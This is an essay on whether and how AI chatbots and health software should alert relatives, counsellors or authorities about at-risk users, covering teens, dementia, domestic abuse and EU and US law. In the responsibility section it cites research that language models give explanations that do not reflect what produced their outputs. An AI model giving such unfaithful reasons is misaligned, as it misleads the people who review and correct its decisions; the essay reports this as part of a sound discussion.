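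People may hide suicidal thoughts partly because they misunderstand what will happen if they disclose them, and services could correct that misunderstanding. Blanchard, in a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, concludes that clients want to know clearly what triggers hospitalisation so that they can decide how much to say. A chatbot company could likewise explain that talking about suicidal thoughts will not by itself cause an alert, if that is true. Users determined to hide a plan could use the explanation to avoid detection, but they can already do so by saying nothing.

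### Homicides after duty-to-warn laws

Laws that followed *Tarasoff* required therapists to warn potential victims, in order to prevent killings. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that these laws instead increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent.

Edwards (2011) gives the details of the method in an earlier version, part of the dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*. It uses homicides from 1981 to 2003, a period in which about 80 per cent of states changed their law. In simplified form, the model is

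log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory law + γ × optional law + controls + state effect + year effect

Each law term is 1 in the years when a state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes nationwide changes. α then measures how a state's homicide rate changes after it adopts a mandatory law, compared with states that did not change their law that year. The controls include unemployment, police spending and cocaine arrests. As a check, Edwards looked for similar effects on crimes such as car theft and robbery, which a therapist's warning should not influence, and found none.

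Edwards describes several ways the laws could have this effect. Patients might conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or therapists might refuse risky patients, but the data can't show which of these happened. In surveys Edwards cites, 25 per cent of therapists in 1978 and 60 per cent in 1993 reported that patients had become more reluctant to talk. Edwards warns, however, that therapists had an incentive to exaggerate the law's harm because it increased their liability.

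The estimate looks too large. Edwards cites a British figure that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5 per cent rise in all homicides would equal half of the killings by that group. That would be a surprisingly large effect for laws that apply only when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, although some of the additional killers might have been people who avoided treatment. States also adopted these laws during the rise and fall of crack cocaine, whose effect on homicide is hard to control for. Economists have since shown that models of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects change over time.

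Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9 per cent more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws, but no increase among adults. The result for teenagers fits the evidence from adolescent medicine. But if mandatory warnings discouraged adult patients enough to increase homicides by 5 per cent, one might expect some effect on adult suicides too. Edwards's studies are a reason to take seriously the risk that patients won't confide, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

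### How much silence would outweigh the alerts

Alerts can still do more good than harm if some people stop confiding. Let *q* be the share of people in danger who stop, B the benefit of a correct alert, and H the good that the conversation itself would have done, for example by persuading someone to call a crisis line. In the earlier example, reviewed alerts reached 81 per cent of the people in danger who confided. Leaving false alarms aside, alerts do more good than harm if

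(1 − *q*) × 0.81 × B > *q* × H

In the Californian trial, promising confidentiality with exceptions instead of complete confidentiality reduced the share willing to return from 72 to 62 per cent, a relative fall of about 14 per cent. At that rate, alerts would do net harm only if a conversation did more than about five times as much good as an alert. If 59 per cent went silent, the worst case the Wisconsin survey might suggest, that threshold would fall to slightly over half as much good.

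The evidence is therefore compatible with either answer, and nobody has measured *q* for chatbots. The average may also matter less than who stops confiding. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 16.3 per cent of participants said AI was their only support, and 70 per cent of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They would lose the most if they stopped confiding. Some of them might switch to a chatbot that promised never to tell anyone, and that chatbot could be worse at responding to a crisis.

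### What chatbot users say about privacy

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate 30 short scenarios each in which someone shared their conversations with ChatGPT. The scenarios varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the content, what the user had been told, and whether anyone had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details. Users generally disapproved of the sharing, giving it an average of 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. The rating fell by about four points when users were not informed, by two when identifying details were left in, and by just over one when the conversations were not anonymised. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a government agency.

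Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, but telling users about the data collection may have mattered more than asking their permission. Users who learned that their data had been collected rated the sharing almost as highly as those who were asked for consent. An alert can't be anonymous, because the recipient has to know whom to help, so only notice and consent, of these safeguards, can fully apply to it.

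The apparent indifference to recipients may not extend beyond those studied, which were all organisations or researchers. None was receiving the data in order to rescue the user. Someone who sees little difference between a hospital and an insurer may still care a great deal whether her sister or the police are told. The finding may therefore be compatible with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as essential, even though the two seem to conflict.

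Technical assurances may do little to reassure people. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues asked 354 Americans who regularly used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to use one. The option to delete conversations or the whole account helped most, while processing everything on the user's own device helped least, even though it is about as private as software can be. Many participants did not understand on-device processing, and some who did expected a less capable chatbot. About one in six doubted that any control could protect them. A company that advertised alerts without human readers might meet the same confusion and distrust.

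Deleting a record also cannot undo an alert that someone, such as the user's mother, has already read. Participants worried about prying spouses, relatives who knew their phone's password, companies using what they had written, and courts examining it. One feared that being too honest about mental health could lead to a visit from the police. However, Kwesi and colleagues did not ask about alerts, and a person who wants control over her records might still want to be rescued.

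Some users want more help. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) cites a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including suggestions of outside resources. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 26 per cent of respondents who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis said they did not want to burden another human. These findings are compatible, because a user can welcome a phone number without wanting the chatbot to call it.

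Nobody seems to have published a survey asking users directly whether AI should alert their family or the police, or whether human review would change their answer. Without one, neither side can claim that users agree with it. Lukas (2024), in *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, found the German public open to combining AI with mental health specialists, but that concerned care, not disclosure. Researchers could adapt the scenarios that Tran and colleagues used, varying who receives the information (a parent, a friend or the police) and whether software or a person decides to disclose it.

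### Consent given in advance

Advance consent addresses much of the problem with trust, because a user who has chosen an alert and its recipient isn't betrayed when it goes out. The user can decide beforehand who is alerted, roughly what they are told, and whether a person must read the conversation first. Consent can't make the software accurate or ensure that the recipient is still a good choice. A general clause in the terms of service does little to establish this kind of consent. In the 2025 interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, 13 of the 21 participants said they never read privacy policies, and seven wrongly believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA protected their chats. Users might confide more in a service that didn't tell them about its alerts, but partly because they would be mistaken about who could find out.

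It is harder to decide whether someone in a crisis may withdraw consent. Psychiatrists and philosophers discuss a similar problem with Ulysses contracts, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. A user might agree to alerts because she expects to refuse help when she most needs it. If her refusal always stops the alert, the agreement fails in the case she made it for. But if her refusal never stops it, she can't block an alert to a recipient who has become dangerous, and knowing that she can't back out may stop her from enrolling or confiding.

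Whether the service should act on her earlier consent could depend on why she withdrew it. If she says "Don't tell my brother, he'll worry", she could have foreseen that objection when she agreed, and the service could still contact him if it had explained at enrolment that such an objection would not cancel her consent. If she says he has started hitting her, that is new information, and the service should not contact him whatever she signed, though it could look for another recipient. A frightened person may give no reason, so the chatbot should ask for one, and if she doesn't answer, the service has grounds for caution about contacting him.

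Low uptake is the more practical limit. Among participants shown each control in the 2026 study by Kwesi and colleagues, 46 per cent had deleted a conversation for emotional privacy, but only 14 per cent had opted out of having emotional conversations used for training. One of the 2025 interviewees said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN." Setting up an alert takes more effort than deleting a conversation or opting out of training, and another person has to agree to it.

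A service could ask every new user whom to contact in an emergency and offer "nobody" as an answer. This would reach people who never open the settings, without treating their silence as consent. But 40.1 per cent of participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* said they had no one they trusted to talk to. The service would have to offer these people a contact they didn't already know, such as a counsellor.

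## When the recipient may be the danger

Even a contact someone chose freely can become dangerous later, and most children and many people with dementia never chose theirs. A service's record of a contact is usually a name, a phone number and perhaps the word "mother" or "son". Neither the service nor a reviewer who works only from the transcript can tell who else reads the messages on that phone.

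Philosophers use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for cases where a measure meant to protect someone leaves them more exposed. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots that comfort lonely people in ways that deepen their dependence. An alert that tells a violent man what a child has said about him would be a clearer example.

### Teenagers and their medical records

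American hospitals already disclose a great deal about teenagers automatically. Every US state lets minors consent to some kinds of care without a parent, typically for sexual health, substance use or mental illness, and those laws also give minors privacy rights. But since April 2021, rules under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, have required hospitals to give patients and their legal representatives prompt electronic access to the patients' records. Most hospitals do this through a patient portal, a website where people read their results and write to their doctors.

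Records are released by default, and Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*, explain why the exceptions help teenagers less than one might expect. A clinician may block access to prevent substantial harm, but not just to keep a parent from reading what a teenager said in confidence. That protection has to come from state confidentiality law. Patients may also ask for privacy, but the clinician may not "improperly encourage or induce" the request, so a nervous doctor may never mention the option to a 15-year-old.

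Withholding sensitive information can be technically hard. Bedgood, Kuelbs and colleagues interviewed 13 Californian health organisations for *Organizational Perspectives on Technical Capabilities and Barriers Related to Pediatric Data Sharing* (2022). Twelve could create a separate type of note for sensitive matters, but only two could withhold information about sensitive medicines. A hospital might therefore hide the note about contraception but still show the prescription.

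Hospitals try to solve the problem with separate accounts, a full one for the teenager and a more limited "proxy" account for the parent. Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, checked who was using the teenagers' accounts at three children's hospitals. A simple program searched 25,642 messages for signs of a guardian, such as the phrase "my son". Doctors then read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital to measure the program's errors, which makes it possible to correct its count:

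true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the hospital in San Diego, the program flagged 53 per cent of the accounts, which were meant to keep guardians out, as used by guardians. Correcting for the program's sensitivity of 81 per cent and specificity of 97 per cent raises that to about 64 per cent. The corrected figures for the other two hospitals were 70 and 76 per cent. Guardians were therefore using most of the active accounts at all three hospitals, but these figures cover only accounts that had sent at least one message, about 38 per cent of the total.

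A language model can be good at spotting messages that guardians send from teenagers' patient portal accounts. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,088 messages from teenagers' accounts at Stanford Children's Health. According to manual reviewers, guardians had written 1,500 of them. The researchers had first refined the model's instructions on 20 other messages until it made no mistakes. When asked to identify the author and draft a reply, GPT-4 recognised 98.3 per cent of the guardians' messages and 88.9 per cent of the teenagers'. It did about equally well when asked only to identify the author.

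It therefore mistook about 26 guardians' messages for teenagers', which could send a confidential reply to a parent, and about 65 teenagers' messages for guardians', which could keep a girl from her own test results. When the model identified the author as a guardian, it was right 96 per cent of the time, but that would have fallen to about 32 per cent if guardians had written only 5 per cent of the messages. The messages also came from just 197 patients at one institution.

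The hospital can't tell whether anything is wrong just from knowing who wrote a message. Ip and colleagues suggest four explanations for guardians' access to teenagers' accounts: staff set up the wrong account, the family misunderstood the system, the teenager willingly shared her password, or the parent took it. The message could read the same in all four cases. Software could ask the teenager through the portal, but the parent may answer. A nurse who sees her alone can ask her and know who is replying.

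Software that writes to families without such a check will occasionally tell the wrong person. In a study covered in Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024), a model drafted replies to 300 messages from the portals of patients aged 12 to 17. Two drafts to caregivers included confidential information the caregivers had not asked for. At that rate, a hospital that sent 3,000 such replies a week without reading them would make this mistake about 20 times.

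### Withholding too much

Other software looks for confidential passages before a note reaches the portal. *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content*, from 2023, describes a statistical model that found 53 per cent of the confidential notes in a test set of 240; 60 per cent of its flags were correct. Its developers judged it too inaccurate to use alone and used it to guide a human reader. In one clinic it flagged 60 notes, 29 of them by the same clinician, and the reader found that this was because an automatic phrase was copying patients' tobacco history into the notes.

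GPT-3.5 erred in the other direction, by marking too many notes as confidential. *Evaluation of a Large Language Model to Identify Confidential Content* (Rabbani, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 300 notes, 91 of which contained something confidential. It caught 88 of those but also marked 172 of the other 209, and 87 per cent of the passages it quoted as evidence did not match the note. Current models would surely quote more accurately, but they still have trouble judging what belongs in a record. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, published in March 2026, tested models that turn a conversation with a doctor into a clinical note. All of them included private information about third parties, and an instruction to protect privacy reduced this but did not stop it. If a mother told her child's doctor about a violent partner, such a note could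 include what she said, and he might read it.

Hiding every note that GPT-3.5 marked would have kept 172 notes from parents for no reason. Withholding information is also a disclosure decision, and it can harm a child whose parents manage her illness. *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* (Granberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 51 pairs of teenagers and caregivers, about half of them living with diabetes, sickle cell disease or inflammatory bowel disease. Nearly everyone accepted that teenagers need some confidentiality, but many caregivers of ill children feared losing track of appointments, test results and medicines. Some participants suggested that the clinician and the teenager agree on what to leave out, which takes a few minutes' conversation and uses what the teenager knows about her parents.

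Parents and professionals disagree about how much a chatbot should report. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as crises, while experts preferred that the chatbot direct the young person to practical or professional help unless there was a crisis. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that parents generally put safety before privacy, though some would monitor less as a child grew older. Parents who volunteer for such research are probably kinder than average, but if a company designs alerts around their wishes, less kind parents will receive the same alerts.

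A service could ask the child before telling a parent. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, mentions designs that require a child's consent before her chatbot shares information with a parent's chatbot, or that let parents see certain information only for a limited time. The review also warns that keeping everything from adults would not always protect children. Even if Sophie Rottenberg had been a child, a consent rule alone would have left her parents as uninformed as they were.

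### Dementia and decision-specific capacity

English law calls a child under 16 Gillick competent if she understands a treatment well enough to consent to it. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* proposes that AI tools that help families with consent should restrict parents' access when such a child asks. The test concerns her understanding of the decision at hand, and the law on adults with dementia takes a similar approach.

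Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must assume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. Adults lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, others must give the person any practical help that might enable them to decide. An unwise choice does not prove that someone lacks capacity.

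A man with dementia who tells a care device that his son is taking his money may be unable to manage his investments but still able to decide that the device shouldn't tell his son what he said. To make that decision, he needs to understand roughly what the device would send, who would get it and what might happen as a result. A diagnosis in his profile doesn't settle whether he understands this, and he may understand it in the morning but not in the evening.

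A device could explain the choice in plain words, ask again the next day and compare his answers. It would have more trouble judging whether the accusation is true. People with dementia quite often believe that relatives are stealing from them when nobody is, but some relatives do steal because they expect that nobody will believe the victim. A social worker can visit while the son is out, look at the bank statements and talk to a daughter. Without such checks, the device may alert the son when he is stealing or report him when he is innocent.

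Many devices for people with cognitive impairment already favour relatives over the user. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with such impairments who used AI for health questions, memory training or company. They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors and family members. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to a caregiver. Others moved authorization from the user to a relative. One man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder and found that the system required a second person to approve the change by face scan.

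Almost all the participants with mild impairment objected to some of these restrictions. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said one who had to consult his family about things he felt able to decide. Doctors and relatives valued the same restrictions, partly because they made somebody accountable. People with severe impairment hardly complained, but Meng and colleagues warn that this may not mean they approved. They used the systems less, relatives often operated the systems for them, and some may have lost the ability to object. A participant with moderate impairment gave a more positive reason for not objecting, saying that he would once have been angry but that the limited information now suited him.

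Meng and colleagues did not study abuse, but their findings suggest that under these designs, an abusive relative who approves each setting would also control who hears about him. Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues report a similar gap in hospital portals for older patients. Fewer than a fifth of American hospitals that allow a caregiver's account also let the patient filter what the caregiver sees.

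Many older people are willing to let their devices share some information about them. In a study published in 2013, Boise and colleagues surveyed 119 older people in Oregon who had sensors in their homes. More than 72 per cent accepted the monitoring and were willing to share the data with a doctor or family, although 60 per cent had concerns about privacy or security, and these grew over the year. Participants with mild cognitive impairment gave similar answers. The survey concerned records of movement and computer use, though, and reporting that a man hasn't got out of bed reveals much less than repeating what he said about his son.

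Care robots can conflict more directly with their owners' wishes, because they can nag, refuse or report. In a 2017 study, Draper and Sorell described such conflicts to 123 older people and carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Participants preferred persuasion and negotiation, and thought the older person's choice should usually prevail. They also saw value in making an agreement before the robot arrived. Such an agreement could name a second contact in case the first is a danger to the older person.

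Software could also follow a rule never to send an accusation to the person accused. The rule would prevent the worst mistakes, but it would fail if the man accused "my boy" but had three sons, or if the daughter who received the alert phoned her brother to ask about it.

### Abuse at home

If an AI system messages an abuser about his victim, he learns that she has talked, and often which device she used. He may punish her and take the device away, leaving her without the one place where she was asking for help. If she has written about leaving, the message also gives him time to stop her, and violence often gets worse around a separation. Even a vague request to "check in" gives him a reason to demand to know what she said.

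An online medical record can reveal to an abuser what a patient has told her doctor. In *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, a survey of general practitioners, one recalled a woman who had disclosed domestic violence and whose partner then opened her record and found the disclosure. Another asked what happens if someone is forced to give access. Staff interviewed for *Primary care staff's views and experience of patients' online access* had similar fears for abused, young and older patients, but they were describing risks they foresaw, not cases they had seen. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review, cites a Swedish survey of portal users aged 15 to 19 in which 7 per cent said that someone had read their records without their consent. These reports show that unwanted access happens, but give little idea of how often it leads to violence.

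For students, the dangerous fact may be their sexuality or gender identity. Bryan and Lurye examined Gaggle's alerts in Vancouver, Washington, and found at least six students whose writing about being gay, transgender or distressed about their gender had reached school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led a student's unsupportive family to learn that the student was LGBTQ. The alert may well have been right about the self-harm, but the harm came from what else the family learned. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 29 per cent of LGBTQ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. The figure can count one incident many times, since several friends may report it.

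Clinicians who deal with abuse take precautions that an automatic alert skips. Dowrick, Dixon and colleagues (2026), in *How do digital access and remote consultations in primary care impact patients*, describe primary care practices that plan safe ways to contact known victims and have receptionists who listen for hesitation on the phone. Patients can name a time when it is safe to talk, or come to a consulting room. *Smartphone applications in domestic abuse referral pathways* advises dentists to create privacy before asking about abuse, to consider whether someone is monitoring the patient's device, and normally to seek her agreement to a referral. *Identifying, assessing and responding to perpetration of domestic abuse*, a guide for mental health staff, adds that reporting an abuser without the victim's knowledge can itself create risks.

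Some professionals are less careful. In *Juggling confidentiality and safety*, a study of how general practitioners record domestic violence, one said he would leave the abuse out of a woman's record if she asked, though he thought he could override her if children were affected. Another thought it right to record the abuse even if the perpetrator might see it, saying "that's one of those things". Software can help with such lapses. According to *Developing and Testing the Usability of a Novel Child Abuse Clinical Decision*, developers of a hospital system for detecting child abuse added a reminder to unshare the note where appropriate, which eased clinicians' worries about what caregivers would see.

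Hospital software can also flag possible abuse that nobody has disclosed. Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, trained a model on the records of 841 women who had joined a hospital's domestic abuse programme and 5,212 similar patients with no recorded abuse. The best version had an AUC of 0.88, which means it ranked the abused woman higher in 88 per cent of random pairs containing one woman from each group. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity and specificity were both a little above 73 per cent. With that accuracy, about one flag in eight would be correct in a clinic where one woman in 20 has an abusive partner.

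In a later group of patients, the model flagged 80.6 per cent of cases before the woman reported the abuse, an average of 3.7 years earlier. This result is weaker than it appears, because the model made a new prediction on each day that a patient had contact with the hospital, and the researchers counted from the first positive one. Some early detections may therefore have been false alarms about patients who happened to be abused later. The records also do not show when the violence began.

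Gu and colleagues intend the score to prompt a sensitive conversation, not to serve as a diagnosis. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a 2026 review, found that software in the clinical studies it covered likewise flagged cases for people to assess. A clinician can send the partner out of the room before asking about abuse. She can also accept "no" for an answer and tell the patient that they can talk about it later. Gu's team plans to build the tool into the electronic medical record, so hospitals will have to keep the score out of any portal the partner can open.

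### Four people who could be told about the girl

The 15-year-old's messages leave open who should hear about them, and each candidate could do something different tonight.

| Recipient | What the recipient could do | What to pass on | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother | Stay with her and lock away medicines | That she shouldn't be alone tonight | Who reads the phone, and how her mother would react |
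| A crisis counsellor | Talk to her now and plan the night with her | Suicidal thoughts and the danger at home | Whether she agrees, and where she is |
| Her school counsellor | See her alone in the morning | Both problems, in outline | Which school she attends, and whether the counsellor would phone home |
| Child protection | Look into the violence and, if necessary, protect her | The hitting, and that a visit could provoke him | Where a worker could meet her away from him |

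Her mother is the only one of the four already in the house, which is why an alert to her is tempting. Let *r* be the chance that the partner reads or hears about the alert, *p* the probability that the suicidal danger is real, B the benefit if the alert reaches only her mother, and H the harm if it reaches him. Ignoring the ordinary cost of a false alarm, the alert is worth sending if

p(1 − r)B > rH, which rearranges to r < pB / (pB + H)

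Suppose that H is four times B. If *p* is 55 per cent, as for a reviewed flag in the earlier example, the service should send the alert only if the chance of the partner learning of it is below 12 per cent. Perfect detection would raise that limit to only 20 per cent. The weights are invented, but the example shows why judging the girl's state of mind more accurately helps so little when the main uncertainty is about the partner.

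The girl has written nothing that gives a value for *r*, but she could probably supply one in a minute if the chatbot asked, "Does he ever look at your mum's phone?" A counsellor could ask the same question, but could also do more after hearing the answer. The counsellor could ring the mother and, if a man picked up, end the call without mentioning the girl. The counsellor might also learn that the mother knows about the hitting and is frightened of him too, in which case sending an alert would mean asking one victim to protect another.

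The crisis counsellor looks like the best first recipient. She is awake and has no tie to the household. California generally lets patients aged 12 and over consent to mental health care themselves, so the girl could talk to the counsellor without anyone calling her mother first. If software offered the connection and the girl accepted, nobody else would have to approve it. But if the counsellor sent a team to the house, the partner might open the door, so somebody needs to consider that risk before a team is sent.

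Only the school counsellor can talk to the girl privately in a place where she would be anyway. The counsellor is therefore a good second recipient, but can't help at 11.40 at night. A general chatbot probably doesn't know which school to call, and some counsellors would phone the mother as soon as they heard about suicidal thoughts. The girl could say whether there is a counsellor she trusts.

Child protection is the only recipient with the power to act against the partner. Whoever makes the report should tell the girl beforehand, even if the law requires the report and she objects to it, because she will have to live with his reaction. She may know which day he works late, and a person who reports the hitting can pass that on and ask the agency to see her at school. Unless she is in immediate danger from him, waiting until morning to arrange this does little harm compared with a badly timed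 visit.

Her next message could change the order. If she writes that she has taken an overdose, she needs an ambulance at once, even though the partner will see it arrive. The service would have to accept that risk, but the crew could treat her without telling him that she had written about him.

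## Responsibility, contestability and the law

If a disclosure puts the girl in danger, she may later ask who decided on it and why. Many people think a person should have made the decision, even if software would have made fewer mistakes. On this view, a service that breaks someone's confidence owes them a decision-maker who can give reasons, answer questions and take the blame.

### Reasons, questions and blame

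Suppose the mother's partner reads an alert and beats the 15-year-old girl, and a social worker later asks the company why it texted that number. A reviewer who approved the alert can explain what she noticed and whether she wondered who else used the phone. The social worker can challenge her answer. The reviewer can apologise, and the company can retrain or dismiss her.

A language model can give reasons for its output and answer questions about them, but those reasons may not describe what produced it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports that models given sample questions whose correct answer was always "A" chose "A" more often on new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern. People do much the same. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of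 stockings. More chose the pair on the far right than any other, but none gave its position as the reason. A service can require both reviewers and software to record their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, so people have less of an advantage over software in explaining decisions than the argument implies.

A program is harder to hold responsible than a person, because it has no job, money or reputation to lose. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it. When a machine learns its own rules from experience, its makers and operators may have neither the knowledge nor the control. In that case, either nobody is responsible for what the machine does or somebody is blamed unfairly.

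The responsibility gap is narrower for alerts than for Matthias's learning machines. No engineer could foresee that this text would reach this man. But somebody at the company chose to let software text an old phone number at night without checking who reads the phone, and could easily foresee that abusers would have some of those phones. People can be responsible for taking a known risk without knowing whom it will harm. The gap that remains is that nobody considered this girl before the message went out.

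On this argument, a victim is owed an individual to blame even if decisions become less accurate, but the additional errors endanger other people. Suppose that out of 10,000 alerts, software would endanger 50 people and human reviewers would endanger 80. Insisting on reviewers then endangers 30 more people so that each victim has an individual to blame. Defenders can reply that people take more care when they must answer for their decisions, but the figure of 80 already includes any benefit from that. They would have to argue that being able to blame someone justifies endangering those 30 people, which few of the 30 would accept.

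### Blame without control

The person blamed for a harm may have had little power to prevent it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

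The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver did do something wrong, so this wasn't pure scapegoating, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that rarely needed help.

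A reviewer is in a similar position if she has two minutes for each conversation and can contact only the mother. Her approval lets the company name someone as responsible but does little to protect the girl. The argument from responsibility therefore supports human review only where reviewers have the time, information and authority to change the result.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, or on the need for the state to treat people as individuals, and finds none sufficient. Huq proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

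Huq wrote mainly about decisions by the state, but the proposal is attractive for alerts too, because the girl could challenge the software that affected her without needing a human reviewer, who might do worse. This option is not yet available to her, because chatbot companies mostly don't learn what happened to the people their software assessed, and they would need to know that to check whether it is calibrated. Software is calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk turn out to be in danger. Even software that was perfectly calibrated for suicide risk would leave out the risk from the partner. Huq's proposal is therefore a poor reason to drop human review now, though it is a reason not to make it permanent.

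The company itself can provide much of what the argument requires. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a grieving customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that automates alerts can likewise publish its rule for sending them, defend it in court and compensate the people it harms.

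These remedies come after the harm, so the girl would gain more from a chance to object before the alert goes out. Software can give her that chance by telling her what it is about to send and to whom. She might raise an objection that nobody foresaw, such as that her mother's phone is broken and her mother has borrowed the partner's. Software that can only follow a fixed rule could not act on such an objection, so a person should be available to stop the message. If a model could understand the objection and act on it as well as a person could, this argument would still support hearing her but would not show that a human had to do it.

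### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, comes closest to a right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

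An unreviewed alert to a parent probably falls under this article. A family that learns a child is suicidal can treat her differently for years, which is at least as significant as the refusal of a loan. An alert that someone reviews may also fall under the article. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag might count as the decision if reviewers approve almost everything the software sends them.

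The rules are stricter for health data, which would include information about suicidal thoughts. Companies may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Elsewhere the regulation lets companies use health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but Article 22 does not include that ground. A service that discovers an emergency could rely on that ground if a person makes the decision, but not if software decides alone. Article 22 therefore makes no direct allowance for urgency, which is the best argument for automation.

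A non-binding recital in the regulation says that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. European regulators have not interpreted this as an absolute ban, and their guidelines mention protecting a child's welfare as a possible reason for such a decision. If a company needs consent to process a child's data, a parent may have to give it, and that same parent may be the one who would receive the alert.

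Nobody can undo an alert, so the right to contest it afterwards gives very little protection. The protection that matters is requiring consent or a specific law before the alert is sent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

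A chatbot's alert to a parent would usually fall outside even this requirement, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include it. The list covers software that sorts emergency calls or decides which ambulance goes first, but this software handles calls only after they arrive. A care device that infers distress from a man's voice could count as high-risk because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, but a chatbot that infers it from typed text would not. Some mental health apps may also qualify as medical devices. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

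### American state laws

American states have regulated what chatbots must say to a user in crisis, but they have mostly not required companies to alert anyone else about that user. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service. From July 2027 they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, New York has a similar law, and those in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027.

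The laws differ in how they describe the task. Oregon's covers self-harm "intent", which Hanson reads as requiring software to infer a user's state of mind from indirect signs. Connecticut's requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in the response. Hanson finds that none of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation or defines terms such as "suicidal ideation". Operators therefore have to guess how certain their software must be before it acts. If lawmakers added a duty to alert parents without changing the wording, each company would in effect decide how many false alarms families should receive.

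Detection can also conflict with privacy law. Hanson points out that in Washington and Connecticut, a conclusion about someone's mental state counts as protected health data even if an algorithm inferred it. So a company may have to work out that a user is suicidal and then restrict what it does with that conclusion.

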